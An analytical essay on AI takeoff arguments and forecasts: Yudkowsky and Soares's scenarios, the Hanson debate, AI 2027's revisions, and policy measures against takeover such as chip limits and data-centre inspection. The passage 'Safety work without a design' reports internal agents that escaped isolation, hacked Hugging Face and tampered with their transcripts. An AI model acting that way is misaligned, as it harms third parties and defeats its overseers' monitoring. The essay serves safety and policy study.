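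In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the Sable story mainly by arguing that any given detail may be wrong, but the ending is predictable because nearly all paths lead to it. They suggest that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than one, and sketch three other openings. In the first, a breakthrough in learning or memory produces much more general AI. In the second, language models stall and someone finds a better algorithm after years of tinkering. In the third, there is no breakthrough, and AI slowly takes over more of the economy until, one ordinary day, it can push people aside.

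These paths involve very different technologies, but they all assume that AI is very hard to align and that a misaligned AI would be powerful enough to win. If either assumption is false, the stories could all fail together. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this, because they say their case ultimately rests on the arguments in Part I of the book, and Norton would agree. The stories illustrate the argument, but having more of them does little to strengthen it.

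The third opening reaches the same ending with slow progress and no decisive discovery. So even if the defence is right that every path ends in disaster, that gives no reason to expect a hard takeoff.

### Rehearsing a response

Even an unlikely scenario can be good practice. Hospitals rehearse for accidents that may never happen, and the staff learn who has the keys and which telephone numbers are out of date. A takeoff scenario could help similarly if it led people to ask who at a laboratory has the authority to stop a training run, or how a government would learn that one had gone wrong.

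The Sable story is only partly suited to this. Its characters make the choices the plot requires, so it can't show whether better choices would have worked. Collier notes that in *AI 2027*, by contrast, people fail for ordinary human reasons and might have done otherwise. But Kraus treats the obstacles Sable has to overcome as a practical list of places where people could do better. For instance, companies could take warning signs more seriously and protect their models from theft, and biological laboratories could tighten their security.

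Yudkowsky and Soares suggest similar measures in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* Governments could require DNA synthesis laboratories to check that they aren't making anything known to be dangerous, and a very large effort could make the internet more secure. They also say that extra time helps only if people use it to change course. The laboratory checks and internet security don't depend on which discovery makes AI dangerous, and they would also help against human attackers if no takeoff ever came.

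## How earlier takeoff arguments and forecasts have fared

Some predictions about AI takeoff are now old enough to check. It is too early to judge the main one, that AI will go from human level to superintelligence within months, but both sides also made smaller predictions. These can be judged on whether AI developed in the predicted direction, on the predicted schedule, and for the predicted reason. Most forecasters have done well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

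### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

The most thorough scoring of the debate is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post. It searches about 700 pages of posts, transcripts and later summaries for predictions on which strong evidence had since emerged, and finds five that were fairly easy to judge.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is hand-coded knowledge a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
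| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters more, algorithms or compute? | Algorithms | Compute and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The first question was about Cyc, a project whose staff typed millions of facts about the world into a database as logical statements. Hanson admired it. Yudkowsky thought it contained almost no knowledge, and suggested replacing every English word in the database with a random string to see what the system could still do. Nothing since 2023 has supported Hanson's view of Cyc, because the leading systems of December 2026 learn from text and practice and don't need such a database. His view of brain emulation also looks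 weaker, since AI now proves famous theorems and nobody has emulated a human brain. But he had only slightly favoured emulation, and both men said their dates were very uncertain, so Yudkowsky deserves little credit for this result.

Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about compute. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. Byrnes's guess about a single gaming card is a recent version of the same belief. Hanson thought that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which describes well how deep learning took off after 2012. Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted Yudkowsky's estimate, because it concerns the best possible program, which nobody has written. But anyone who relied on it in 2008 would have wrongly expected small projects with clever ideas to lead the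 field.

Some readers of the post replied that compute was only a prerequisite, and that most innovation since then had come from algorithms. Evidence from 2026 partly supports them, because METR doesn't think faster growth in training compute explains Anthropic's recent acceleration. But the laboratories develop these algorithms on enormous stocks of chips, so Hanson still deserves most of the credit.

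The score for sharing is the most disputed. Yudkowsky expected that two AIs that had each formed their own concept of an apple would have thoughts "written in a different language". The post gave this point to Hanson because nearly everyone now uses neural networks, mostly transformers, and engineers can reuse parts of one network in another or even average two networks together. Several readers would have scored it for Yudkowsky because averaging works only for networks with a shared starting point, and one language model can learn from another only by training on its output, which is still broadly true.

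For takeoff, however, it matters more whether an improvement stays inside the project that made it. Hanson looks right that improvements spread, since an idea that improves one transformer usually improves others too. Christiano now worries that laboratories could not keep the methods for building superintelligence secret even if they tried.

Two more questions were too vague to score. Yudkowsky thought that roughly ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated AI from superhuman ability, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. The author leaned towards Hanson. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) attributes recent progress to initial training on data, reinforcement learning, longer thinking on each problem, and better software around the model. These could count as four big ideas or thousands of small ones, depending on how finely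 one divides them.

The other vague question was how far AI would depend on knowledge that people had already accumulated. When AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in 2017 without studying any human games, Yudkowsky cited it as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools that could do this. Language models then turned out to need a large share of everything people have written, which supports Hanson's view, although they now also improve by trial and error.

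Hanson wins 3–2 on the five clearer questions, the narrowest possible margin without ties. If the readers who disputed the sharing question are right, Yudkowsky wins 3–2. The author concluded that Hanson did a little better, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for him. One commenter more usefully gave Yudkowsky the advantage on how soon AI would come and how general it would be, and Hanson the advantage on compute, huge investment and large projects selling their products to the world. Hanson's successes bear more directly on a hard takeoff because they concern whether one small project could leave everyone else behind.

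### From the village idiot to Einstein

In 2008 Yudkowsky also argued that the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, not at opposite ends as people usually picture them. He argued that an AI moving up this scale would look stupid for a long time and then pass through the entire human range before people had adjusted.

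This is a claim about distance, and drawing a conclusion about time from it requires an assumption about speed. Chess was already a counterexample. A program first beat a human in tournament play in 1967, but none beat the world champion until thirty years later. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that chess programs have no general intelligence.

Language models are a better test. By Patel's dates, they crossed the human range in mathematics in about three years, from 2023 to 2026. That is about 4 percent of the time since AI research began, so the range looks narrow on that timescale. But in the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected the jump in capability to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Three years was long enough for companies to release many intermediate models and for a large industry to grow around them.

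AI hasn't crossed the range of human ability in most other skills, as Patel accepts. The single line from village idiot to Einstein therefore misled people in a way that neither side stressed in 2008. An AI can be near Einstein's level at proofs and below the village idiot's at learning a new job, so there is no single date when it reaches human level.

Yudkowsky conceded part of this in 2021. In comments on a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". He argued that reality had turned out more extreme than the cautious version of his view. That is fair about generality. But when a method generalises early, while it is still weak, the world also gets years of useful systems before anything superhuman appears, which is closer to what Christiano expected.

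In the same comments, Yudkowsky was confident only that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would take off. He thought a von Neumann who could read his own code and test changes to it very likely could take off too, and he was less sure about anything weaker. This version is easier to test. He would have been wrong if laboratories let systems as capable as von Neumann in every field work on their own design for several years and saw no takeoff.

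### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the most exact takeoff forecast. They wrote it as a dated story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. In the story, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

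The story also assumes some discoveries. In the spring of 2027, a fictional company gives its models a memory and lets them reason in lists of numbers ("neuralese") instead of words. It also finds a better way to train models on the results of their own best work. These discoveries are at grade 2 or better on the scale of specificity, like the advances in the Sable story. The rest of the speed comes from many small gains. An index of Alexander's writing, *ai 2027*, quotes his explanation that "all these little boosts will compound on themselves" into a takeoff of about a year. Part of the evidence was a survey in which AI researchers said how much faster they could work with many AI assistants and no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster, which is weak evidence for such a fast takeoff.

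In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a story similar to *AI 2027* about the years up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says one could mistake it for a slightly garbled history. He guessed what would happen in the next year, treated the guess as fact and then guessed the year after. He told Clara Collier in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that this worked better than he expected. But Kokotajlo has pointed out that the earlier story covered fairly ordinary growth, whereas *AI 2027* continues into an intelligence explosion. His earlier success is therefore good evidence for his forecast of the run-up to a takeoff, but much weaker evidence for his forecast of the takeoff itself.

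The authors have revised their dates in both directions since then:

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one |
| February 2026 | Measured progress is at about 65 percent of the story's pace (raised to 75 percent in July) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
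| August 2026 | Forecasts become slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The milestones differ from row to row, so the dates aren't directly comparable. Automating coding is easier than building a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

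The AI Futures Project first revised the forecast in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), having become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's numbers with actual results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the story had 85 percent by mid-2025, while the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue slightly beat the story's $18 billion. The story's takeoff begins after 21 months, at the start of 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months, in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

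A serious miss did not show in that average. A critic noted that, by the group's own estimates, AI was speeding up research by only 17 percent as much as the story had predicted. That speedup drives the takeoff, whereas test scores and revenue are only signs of progress. In February 2026 the story seemed badly wrong about the mechanism, though roughly right about the trend.

The April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) came partly from new data showing that AI could complete steadily longer tasks and partly from Kokotajlo relaxing a requirement. He had thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks with 80 percent reliability before it could automate coding, and he cut this to one year because a new Anthropic model impressed him. The cut may have been good judgment, but nobody can check it against a measurement. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines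 Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that the method had "huge weaknesses", among them that full automation might not correspond to any finite task length.

Then METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put actual progress five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 percent. Depending on the author, they now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

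They deserve credit for publishing such figures and saying plainly that their model failed. But their forecasts moved years later and then years earlier within twelve months, so any one of the dates deserves little weight. They changed their minds because of a measurement of speed, not because either discovery in the story had been made.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the story with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the tasks AI can complete in the story are more than a hundred times as long as those it completes in the companies' own research. If the length of real tasks AI can complete were doubling about every four months, as it is for test tasks, a hundredfold gap would amount to a delay of a little over two years. Naam says that it is growing more slowly than that and that the gap is widening.

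Lifland and Kokotajlo had found in February that AI progress on task length, as measured by METR's tests, was almost exactly on the predicted pace. It was only 66 percent of the pace shown in a graph they originally published, which contained an error. The same prediction can look accurate, somewhat too fast or far too fast, depending on the tasks and curve used. Naam's tasks are messier and closer to what automating research would require, so his comparison seriously challenges the 2027 date.

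### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano is the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff, so his latest statements carry more weight than they would from someone who had long expected a sudden takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, and he wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they could secure their models and methods. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, quoted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

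This doesn't mean Christiano has adopted Yudkowsky's view. Superintelligence could arrive within a year and still follow a long, fairly smooth climb, and he expects it because, as he has argued for years, AI will automate more and more of its own development. In 2021 he guessed that progress would be about twice as fast once AI did most of the work, and would then keep accelerating. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that figure, although AI led only about a quarter of the company's research in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

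His 2018 prediction, that a four-year doubling of world output would come before a one-year doubling, is in more doubt. No four-year doubling is under way, so the prediction would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year. In that case, he would have been right that weaker AI would come first and be useful, but wrong that it would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived. He always allowed for this, giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

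Many forecasters revised their views in the same direction that month, but they were mostly reacting to the same report, so their revisions don't each count as separate evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, complains that many of them were only catching up with what the laboratories had been saying for months. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

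METR's report also gives more evidence about when AI will automate AI research than about what would follow. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson updates strongly towards early automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that people who expect AI to stall outside AI research, for lack of data in other fields, have no reason to change their minds. METR didn't measure whether progress in AI research would carry over to other fields, which is the point on which the two sides disagree most.

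### Forecasts that AI would not speed up

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), the sceptic El Louadi compared the takeoff argument with the evidence and found "no phase transition, no inflection point". He also argued that returns were diminishing, since annual research and development spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while the annual gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

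Both pieces of evidence were weak even then. Exam scores can't exceed 100 percent, so gains have to shrink near the top. A model that goes from 80 to 90 percent halves its errors and gains ten points, but halving them again adds only five. El Louadi's graph of smooth progress has a worse problem. He used a standard formula to convert growth in training compute into expected performance, instead of plotting test results. If AI had started to speed up its own development, his line could not have shown it.

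El Louadi's claim that nothing was accelerating was doubtful when he made it and looks wrong a year later. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) that the length of tasks AI could complete had historically doubled about every 210 days, but had doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. By November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

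His narrower claim, that no AI had shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction, has held up better and is still true. But he treated sixty years without it as a reason to doubt that it would come soon, even though no machine could do any AI research for most of that time.

Greenblatt was cautious for a different reason. He thought fully automated AI research before 2028 would mostly require "some reasonably large trend-breaking breakthrough". Progress has since sped up a great deal, but no one has pointed to a single discovery that caused it. If full automation arrives in 2027 by the same route, a careful forecaster will have wrongly assumed that it required an unspecified breakthrough.

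Davidson thinks the recent acceleration also refutes the strongest version of the compute objection, in which extra AI labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic's researchers may also have had more compute for experiments, so Davidson's conclusion is slightly too strong. The acceleration doesn't refute the milder version, in which a shortage of compute starts to matter later, and which Davidson always found more plausible.

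Ege Erdil has shortened his timeline a lot for a sceptic. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, and by late November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. Another sceptical forecast from 2025, *my ai predictions for 2027*, predicts that people will broadly acknowledge by the end of 2027 that language models have reached a plateau. Things would have to change quickly in the remaining year for that to happen. One reply at the time said that believers also expected AGI later than 2027, but some of them no longer do.

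Todd scored a wider group of forecasters over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on world events, underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and a good rule would have been to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. This counts against the sceptics, but it covers one short period in which progress sped up, so anyone who extended the earlier trend would have underestimated it. It also doesn't show that company leaders would be as reliable about superintelligence, on which they have no record.

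### Right about the outcome, wrong about the route

Yudkowsky said in 2008 that AI would become very general and very powerful, and many people who dismissed him then have since been surprised. How much this should raise confidence in his takeoff argument depends on how AI advanced.

Suppose that in 2008 a believer gave a 60 percent chance that AI would do important research by 2026, with 50 percent for a small project with a brilliant new algorithm and 10 percent for a large industry with vast amounts of compute. A sceptic gave 20 percent, with 5 percent for the small project and 15 percent for the industry. Someone who learns only that AI now does important research should favour the believer by three to one, but should favour the sceptic by three to two after also learning that the industry did it.

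The numbers are invented, but the result can be this lopsided whenever a forecaster puts most of the probability on one route. The route also affects what to expect next. Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local takeoff because he pictured a few insights running on modest hardware. If AI became powerful in another way, his success in predicting that it would become powerful is little evidence that takeoff would be sudden. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make growth much faster, but across the whole economy instead of inside one project. His correct view of compute and shared progress supports his prediction that growth would be widespread, but it is little evidence of how fast that growth would be.

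A forecaster can avoid this penalty by saying in advance that the route doesn't matter and giving a separate reason to expect the outcome. Good came close to this in 1965, because his argument applies to any machine that is better than people at designing machines. But he kept the argument that general by saying nothing about speed, and the one date he gave, the end of the twentieth century, was wrong.

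The records are too small to show who is reliable. The scorer of the 2008 debate chose questions that later evidence could settle, which excluded the debate's central question, and another reader would have chosen differently. The questions also overlap. Once designs converged on neural networks, Hanson was likely to win on both sharing and the spread of improvements, so these are closer to one success than two. Neither man attached probabilities to most of his claims, so nobody can check whether what he called likely happened more often than what he called doubtful.

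Predictions made in advance, on points where people disagree, are much more informative. Patel collected some from Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Superintelligence by the end of 2027 would count heavily against Erdil's median of 2040. Its absence would count less heavily against Kokotajlo, who doesn't claim to be certain of the year, but a prediction he chose himself would still have failed.

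## Planning for a takeoff whose cause is unknown

Governments and laboratories have to make decisions before anyone knows whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is right. A takeoff scenario can help with some of these decisions even if nobody can describe the step that would cause the takeoff.

### Forecasts, scenarios and robust choice

A forecast estimates how likely an event is, whereas scenario planning means assuming the event happens and examining whether people would cope. A water company, for example, can work out how long its reservoirs would last in a three-year drought without predicting one.

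*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, is an official example. Its analysts chose six factors that seemed both influential and very uncertain, and combined them into five contrasting stories. The stories leave out new government policies so that officials can add one and see what it would change. But six factors with only two possible values each would give 64 combinations, so a policy that works in all five stories has been tested against only a small share of the possibilities. The fault-tree experiments also suggest that officials will forget about causes missing from the report.

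The American research organisation RAND uses games instead. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe exercises in which a simulated National Security Advisor leads players through an acute crisis that is also a sign that AI is transforming the world. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draws on 26 games about economic disruption. He collects the capabilities and plans that players thought they would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control were all close to collapse. A government can use such games to find out which capabilities and plans it lacks, but the games are not evidence that the crisis is likely, because their designers chose it.

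A planner without a good forecast can favour robust measures, which do tolerably well across several possible causes, over measures that do very well under a single cause and badly under the rest. Several recent strategies follow this idea. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prioritise measures that avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible national strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps". A third RAND proposal, summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter *Import AI 473* (2026), recommends spending money now to keep options open, for instance on ways to see who has computing power, technology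 to verify agreements, and plans for a crisis.

Robust choice still requires judgments about probability, because someone has to decide which causes are plausible enough to plan for. Nordmann's complaint about bare possibilities applies to that decision.

### Five measures against three causes

A planner might take three possible causes of a hard takeoff seriously. Laboratories might reach superintelligence by scaling up present methods, AI running in large data centres might take over research, or somebody might find the new paradigm Byrnes expects, which would need very little compute.

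The table gives each of five measures a score from 0 (no help) to 4 (could prevent the takeoff or slow it a lot). The scores are rough judgments that assume governments carry out each measure competently.

| Measure | Scaling | AI-run research | Low-compute paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Data-centre inspection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety research on present models | 3 | 2 | 1 |
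| Restraint in publishing research | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Emergency readiness | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Chip limits work best against a takeoff driven by scaling because they restrict its main input. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a very strict limit that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

Limits are less reliable against AI-run research. Eth and Davidson argued in their Forethought report that software could plausibly keep accelerating even if the stock of hardware stayed constant. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate of how far thinking can replace experiments is right, the score of 2 should be closer to 4. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is stronger than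 a simple freeze on chips because monitors would also stop AI research in the large clusters.

Even the eight-chip limit would do almost nothing against Byrnes's paradigm. The two-week training run he expects on ten chips would take seventeen and a half days on eight. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concludes that once people know how the paradigm works, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

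Inspection does best against AI-run research, because inspectors could see what the machines are doing as well as how many there are. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, data-centre operators and AI companies develop ways to pause particular research workloads. Byrnes considers it "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run. Inspection still gets 1 in the last column, because an AI in a large data centre might find the new paradigm, and inspectors would then have some chance of noticing before the method spread.

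Safety research on present models should carry over best if superintelligence is a larger version of them. If AI is redesigning its successors every few weeks, the findings could soon be out of date. Few of them would probably apply to a system that learns in a completely different way.

The order is nearly reversed for restraint in publishing. The recipe for scaling is already well known, and the leading laboratories keep many of their newer methods to themselves. But Byrnes thinks his paradigm will come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their papers and code online, so restraint would act directly on the cause he fears. He also thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this activity that discussing it is a waste of time. The score of 3 does not account for this difficulty, which is the main one.

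Emergency readiness includes clear authority to shut systems down, networks that operators can isolate, and medical supplies. Most of it works the same way whichever discovery made the AI dangerous. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. Building vaccine factories in advance would help under any of the three causes. Byrnes would probably score readiness below 2 in the last column, because he expects the first superintelligence of this kind to be able to overpower all opposition.

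Chip limits are the best measure in the first column, inspection in the second, and restraint in publishing in the third. A planner who wants the best result in the worst case should choose emergency readiness, although it isn't the best measure under any cause. If Byrnes is right and readiness should score 1 in the last column, it loses that advantage.

A planner who uses probabilities gets a different answer. If all three causes are equally likely, inspection has the highest average, at about 2.7. Restraint in publishing beats it only if the low-compute paradigm has more than about a 56 percent chance of being the cause, with the rest split equally between the other two. Chip limits come first only if scaling has more than a 50 percent chance.

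A planner can also combine measures. If we take the better score in each column, inspection and restraint in publishing together score 3, 4 and 3, which is better coverage than any other pair. Without restraint in publishing, no combination scores above 2 against the low-compute paradigm. The available measures therefore leave a large gap against the cause that people can describe least well.

### The argument for acting early

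Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which cause will operate. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they argue that uncertainty is itself a reason to act soon. Their reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. AI may have a threshold beyond which its abilities grow very quickly.
2. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so people may get little warning.
3. Useful preparations take a long time.
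4. Therefore people should start before there is clear evidence that a takeoff is near.

They illustrate the second step with bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then covers the dish within hours. If someone first notices it when it covers 1 percent of the dish, it will cover the rest in less than seven hours.

Models can also grow quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the largest ones grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, though the figure for GPT-4 is unofficial. At that pace, a model three or four times larger, which they think might be enough to cross the threshold, would arrive in less than ten months. If an international inspection system takes three years to build, a government that waits to start until the last model before the threshold appears will finish more than two years late.

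The argument about timing doesn't need a precise probability, but the amount worth spending depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Even a very uncertain probability can justify inexpensive preparations, though often not expensive ones. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and each of two measures would remove a tenth of the risk. If one measure costs half a unit and the other costs ten, the first is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5 percent, and the second when it is above 10 percent. A planner who can say only that the chance is between 1 and 30 percent should adopt the first measure but can't yet decide about the second.

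Planners can also treat building the power to halt AI development as a separate decision from using it. Suppose preparation costs one unit, a halt costs 100, and there is a 10 percent chance of a clear warning. Preparing now and halting only after a warning costs 11 units on average, far less than halting at once.

Waiting in this way works only if there is a warning. Byrnes thinks a single training run might complete the takeoff, in which case there would be none. That possibility is a strong reason to act early, but it is also the one that chip limits and inspection would do least to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the threshold might instead lie in the next generation of very large models, where chip limits would work. The lack of warning therefore supports their proposed limits to the extent that the threshold depends on large amounts of compute.

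### Pascal's mugging

Critics compare arguments like this one to Pascal's mugging, a problem that Yudkowsky himself named in 2007. In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with a huge sum tomorrow. You think the chance that he will keep his word is one in a trillion. He then offers a quadrillion dollars, which at those odds is worth a thousand dollars on average, so by simple expected-value reasoning you should hand over the wallet. If you hesitate, he can raise the offer. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed, even if they disagree about how.

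The comparison fails for AI-run research. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of a 20 percent chance of compressing ten years of progress into one may be badly wrong, but the chance is far above one in a trillion. People routinely insure against dangers with much less than a 20 percent chance of happening. METR has also measured an acceleration of the kind we would expect if the argument were right.

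It has more force against the bare claim that some discovery could cause a takeoff at any time. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk, recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945 somebody asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the nitrogen reaction could sustain itself and decided that the margin of safety was satisfactory. They could do this because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do such a calculation for a discovery that has not been described, and people who believe in it can ask for more precautions every year.

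A danger that can't be ruled out isn't necessarily improbable, so a planner shouldn't ignore the third cause. One reasonable response is to set a modest budget for dangers that nobody can describe, and to ask for evidence about a particular mechanism before exceeding it. Byrnes's evidence from the cortex would justify spending more than that minimum on his paradigm, although his compute estimate is still only a guess.

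### Precautions that conflict

Pascal argued that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, but different gods might demand different things. Planning for a takeoff has a similar problem, because different scenarios lead to conflicting recommendations. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean et al., 2026) recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public, and letting dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop people publishing more powerful AI methods. Byrnes expects a much sharper takeoff if word gets out about how his paradigm works. He thinks a deliberate slowdown would require excellent secrecy and one group far enough ahead to give up its lead, and that even this would gain only months.

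Publishing research openly makes sense if a takeoff needs huge data centres, because outsiders can check each other's work while governments control the chips. If a takeoff needs only ten chips, publication gives everyone a method they can use. The prospect of a fast takeoff can also give a government a reason to race if it fears a rival will get there first, or give both governments a reason to stop.

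A precaution against one cause of takeoff may make another more likely. Tight chip limits, for example, would give researchers a reason to look for methods that need fewer chips. Byrnes describes a related problem with public campaigns. People working on alternatives to language models, he says, can present themselves as allies of those who want to pause AI, because both groups dislike language models. He thinks these researchers are sincere but are doing the most dangerous kind of work.

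The conflict is mostly between final commitments. A government can train inspectors, improve computer security and decide who may order a shutdown without choosing between openness and secrecy. It can also postpone some choices until there is evidence about the cause. The choice about whether to publish is hard to postpone, because nobody can withdraw a method once thousands of people have copied it. Temporarily withholding methods that would greatly reduce the compute required is therefore more robust than publishing them. For most other research, withholding would probably do too much harm to science and to outside checks on the laboratories.

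### Safety work without a design

Engineers usually need to know how a machine works before they can make it safe. This is a serious objection to safety research aimed at an unspecified breakthrough, but it applies more strongly to some of that research than to the rest.

Isolation and monitoring depend less on a system's design. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. They instead coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. A laboratory that can't contain today's systems would be badly prepared for an unfamiliar one. Chan and colleagues propose running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which would make sense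 for a wide range of designs.

Other work needs only a description of what the future system does, which is the grade 2 case. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to keep learning after its developers have tested it, so it could lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it later. Researchers can plan now to repeat the tests without knowing how the learning works.

Making such a system want the right things will probably require much more detail. Byrnes thinks researchers should work on this before the new paradigm looks relevant, and he studies the brain for that purpose. But he also hopes that attempts to build AI from the workings of the cortex will keep failing until there is a better safety plan. These aims can conflict, because understanding brain-like learning well enough to make it safe might also help somebody build it.

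Waiting for AI to do the safety work is not a good solution in his scenario. He argues that by the time the new systems could contribute much, inventing superintelligence would be easier for them than solving the safety problem. This objection is weaker for AI-run research that uses today's methods, since existing models can find ways to reduce some well-defined faults.

### Signs of which cause is at work

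A planner who postpones a choice needs to know what evidence would settle it. The three causes should leave different traces:

| Cause | Early sign | Why people might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Larger models keep gaining broad abilities at the expected rate or faster | Companies use their strongest models internally first |
| AI-run research | Software improves faster without more compute for experiments | AI labour and compute usually grow together |
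| Low-compute paradigm | A small system learns unfamiliar tasks from very little experience | Early versions may look like toys |

The right response would depend on which signs appear. If progress closely follows training compute, governments should give more weight to chip limits. If progress speeds up while compute stays flat, inspectors need access to the research itself. If a system trained on a few chips masters unfamiliar games faster than people do, governments should worry less about where the giant data centres are and more about who has the code.

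People may still interpret the same sign differently. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that some observers see researchers' use of AI as the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare it to the change from machine code to modern programming languages, or from paper to spreadsheets. It would therefore help to agree in advance on what result would count and what should follow. For example, a government could require an outside review if software efficiency doubled in half the usual time while research compute rose by less than a tenth.

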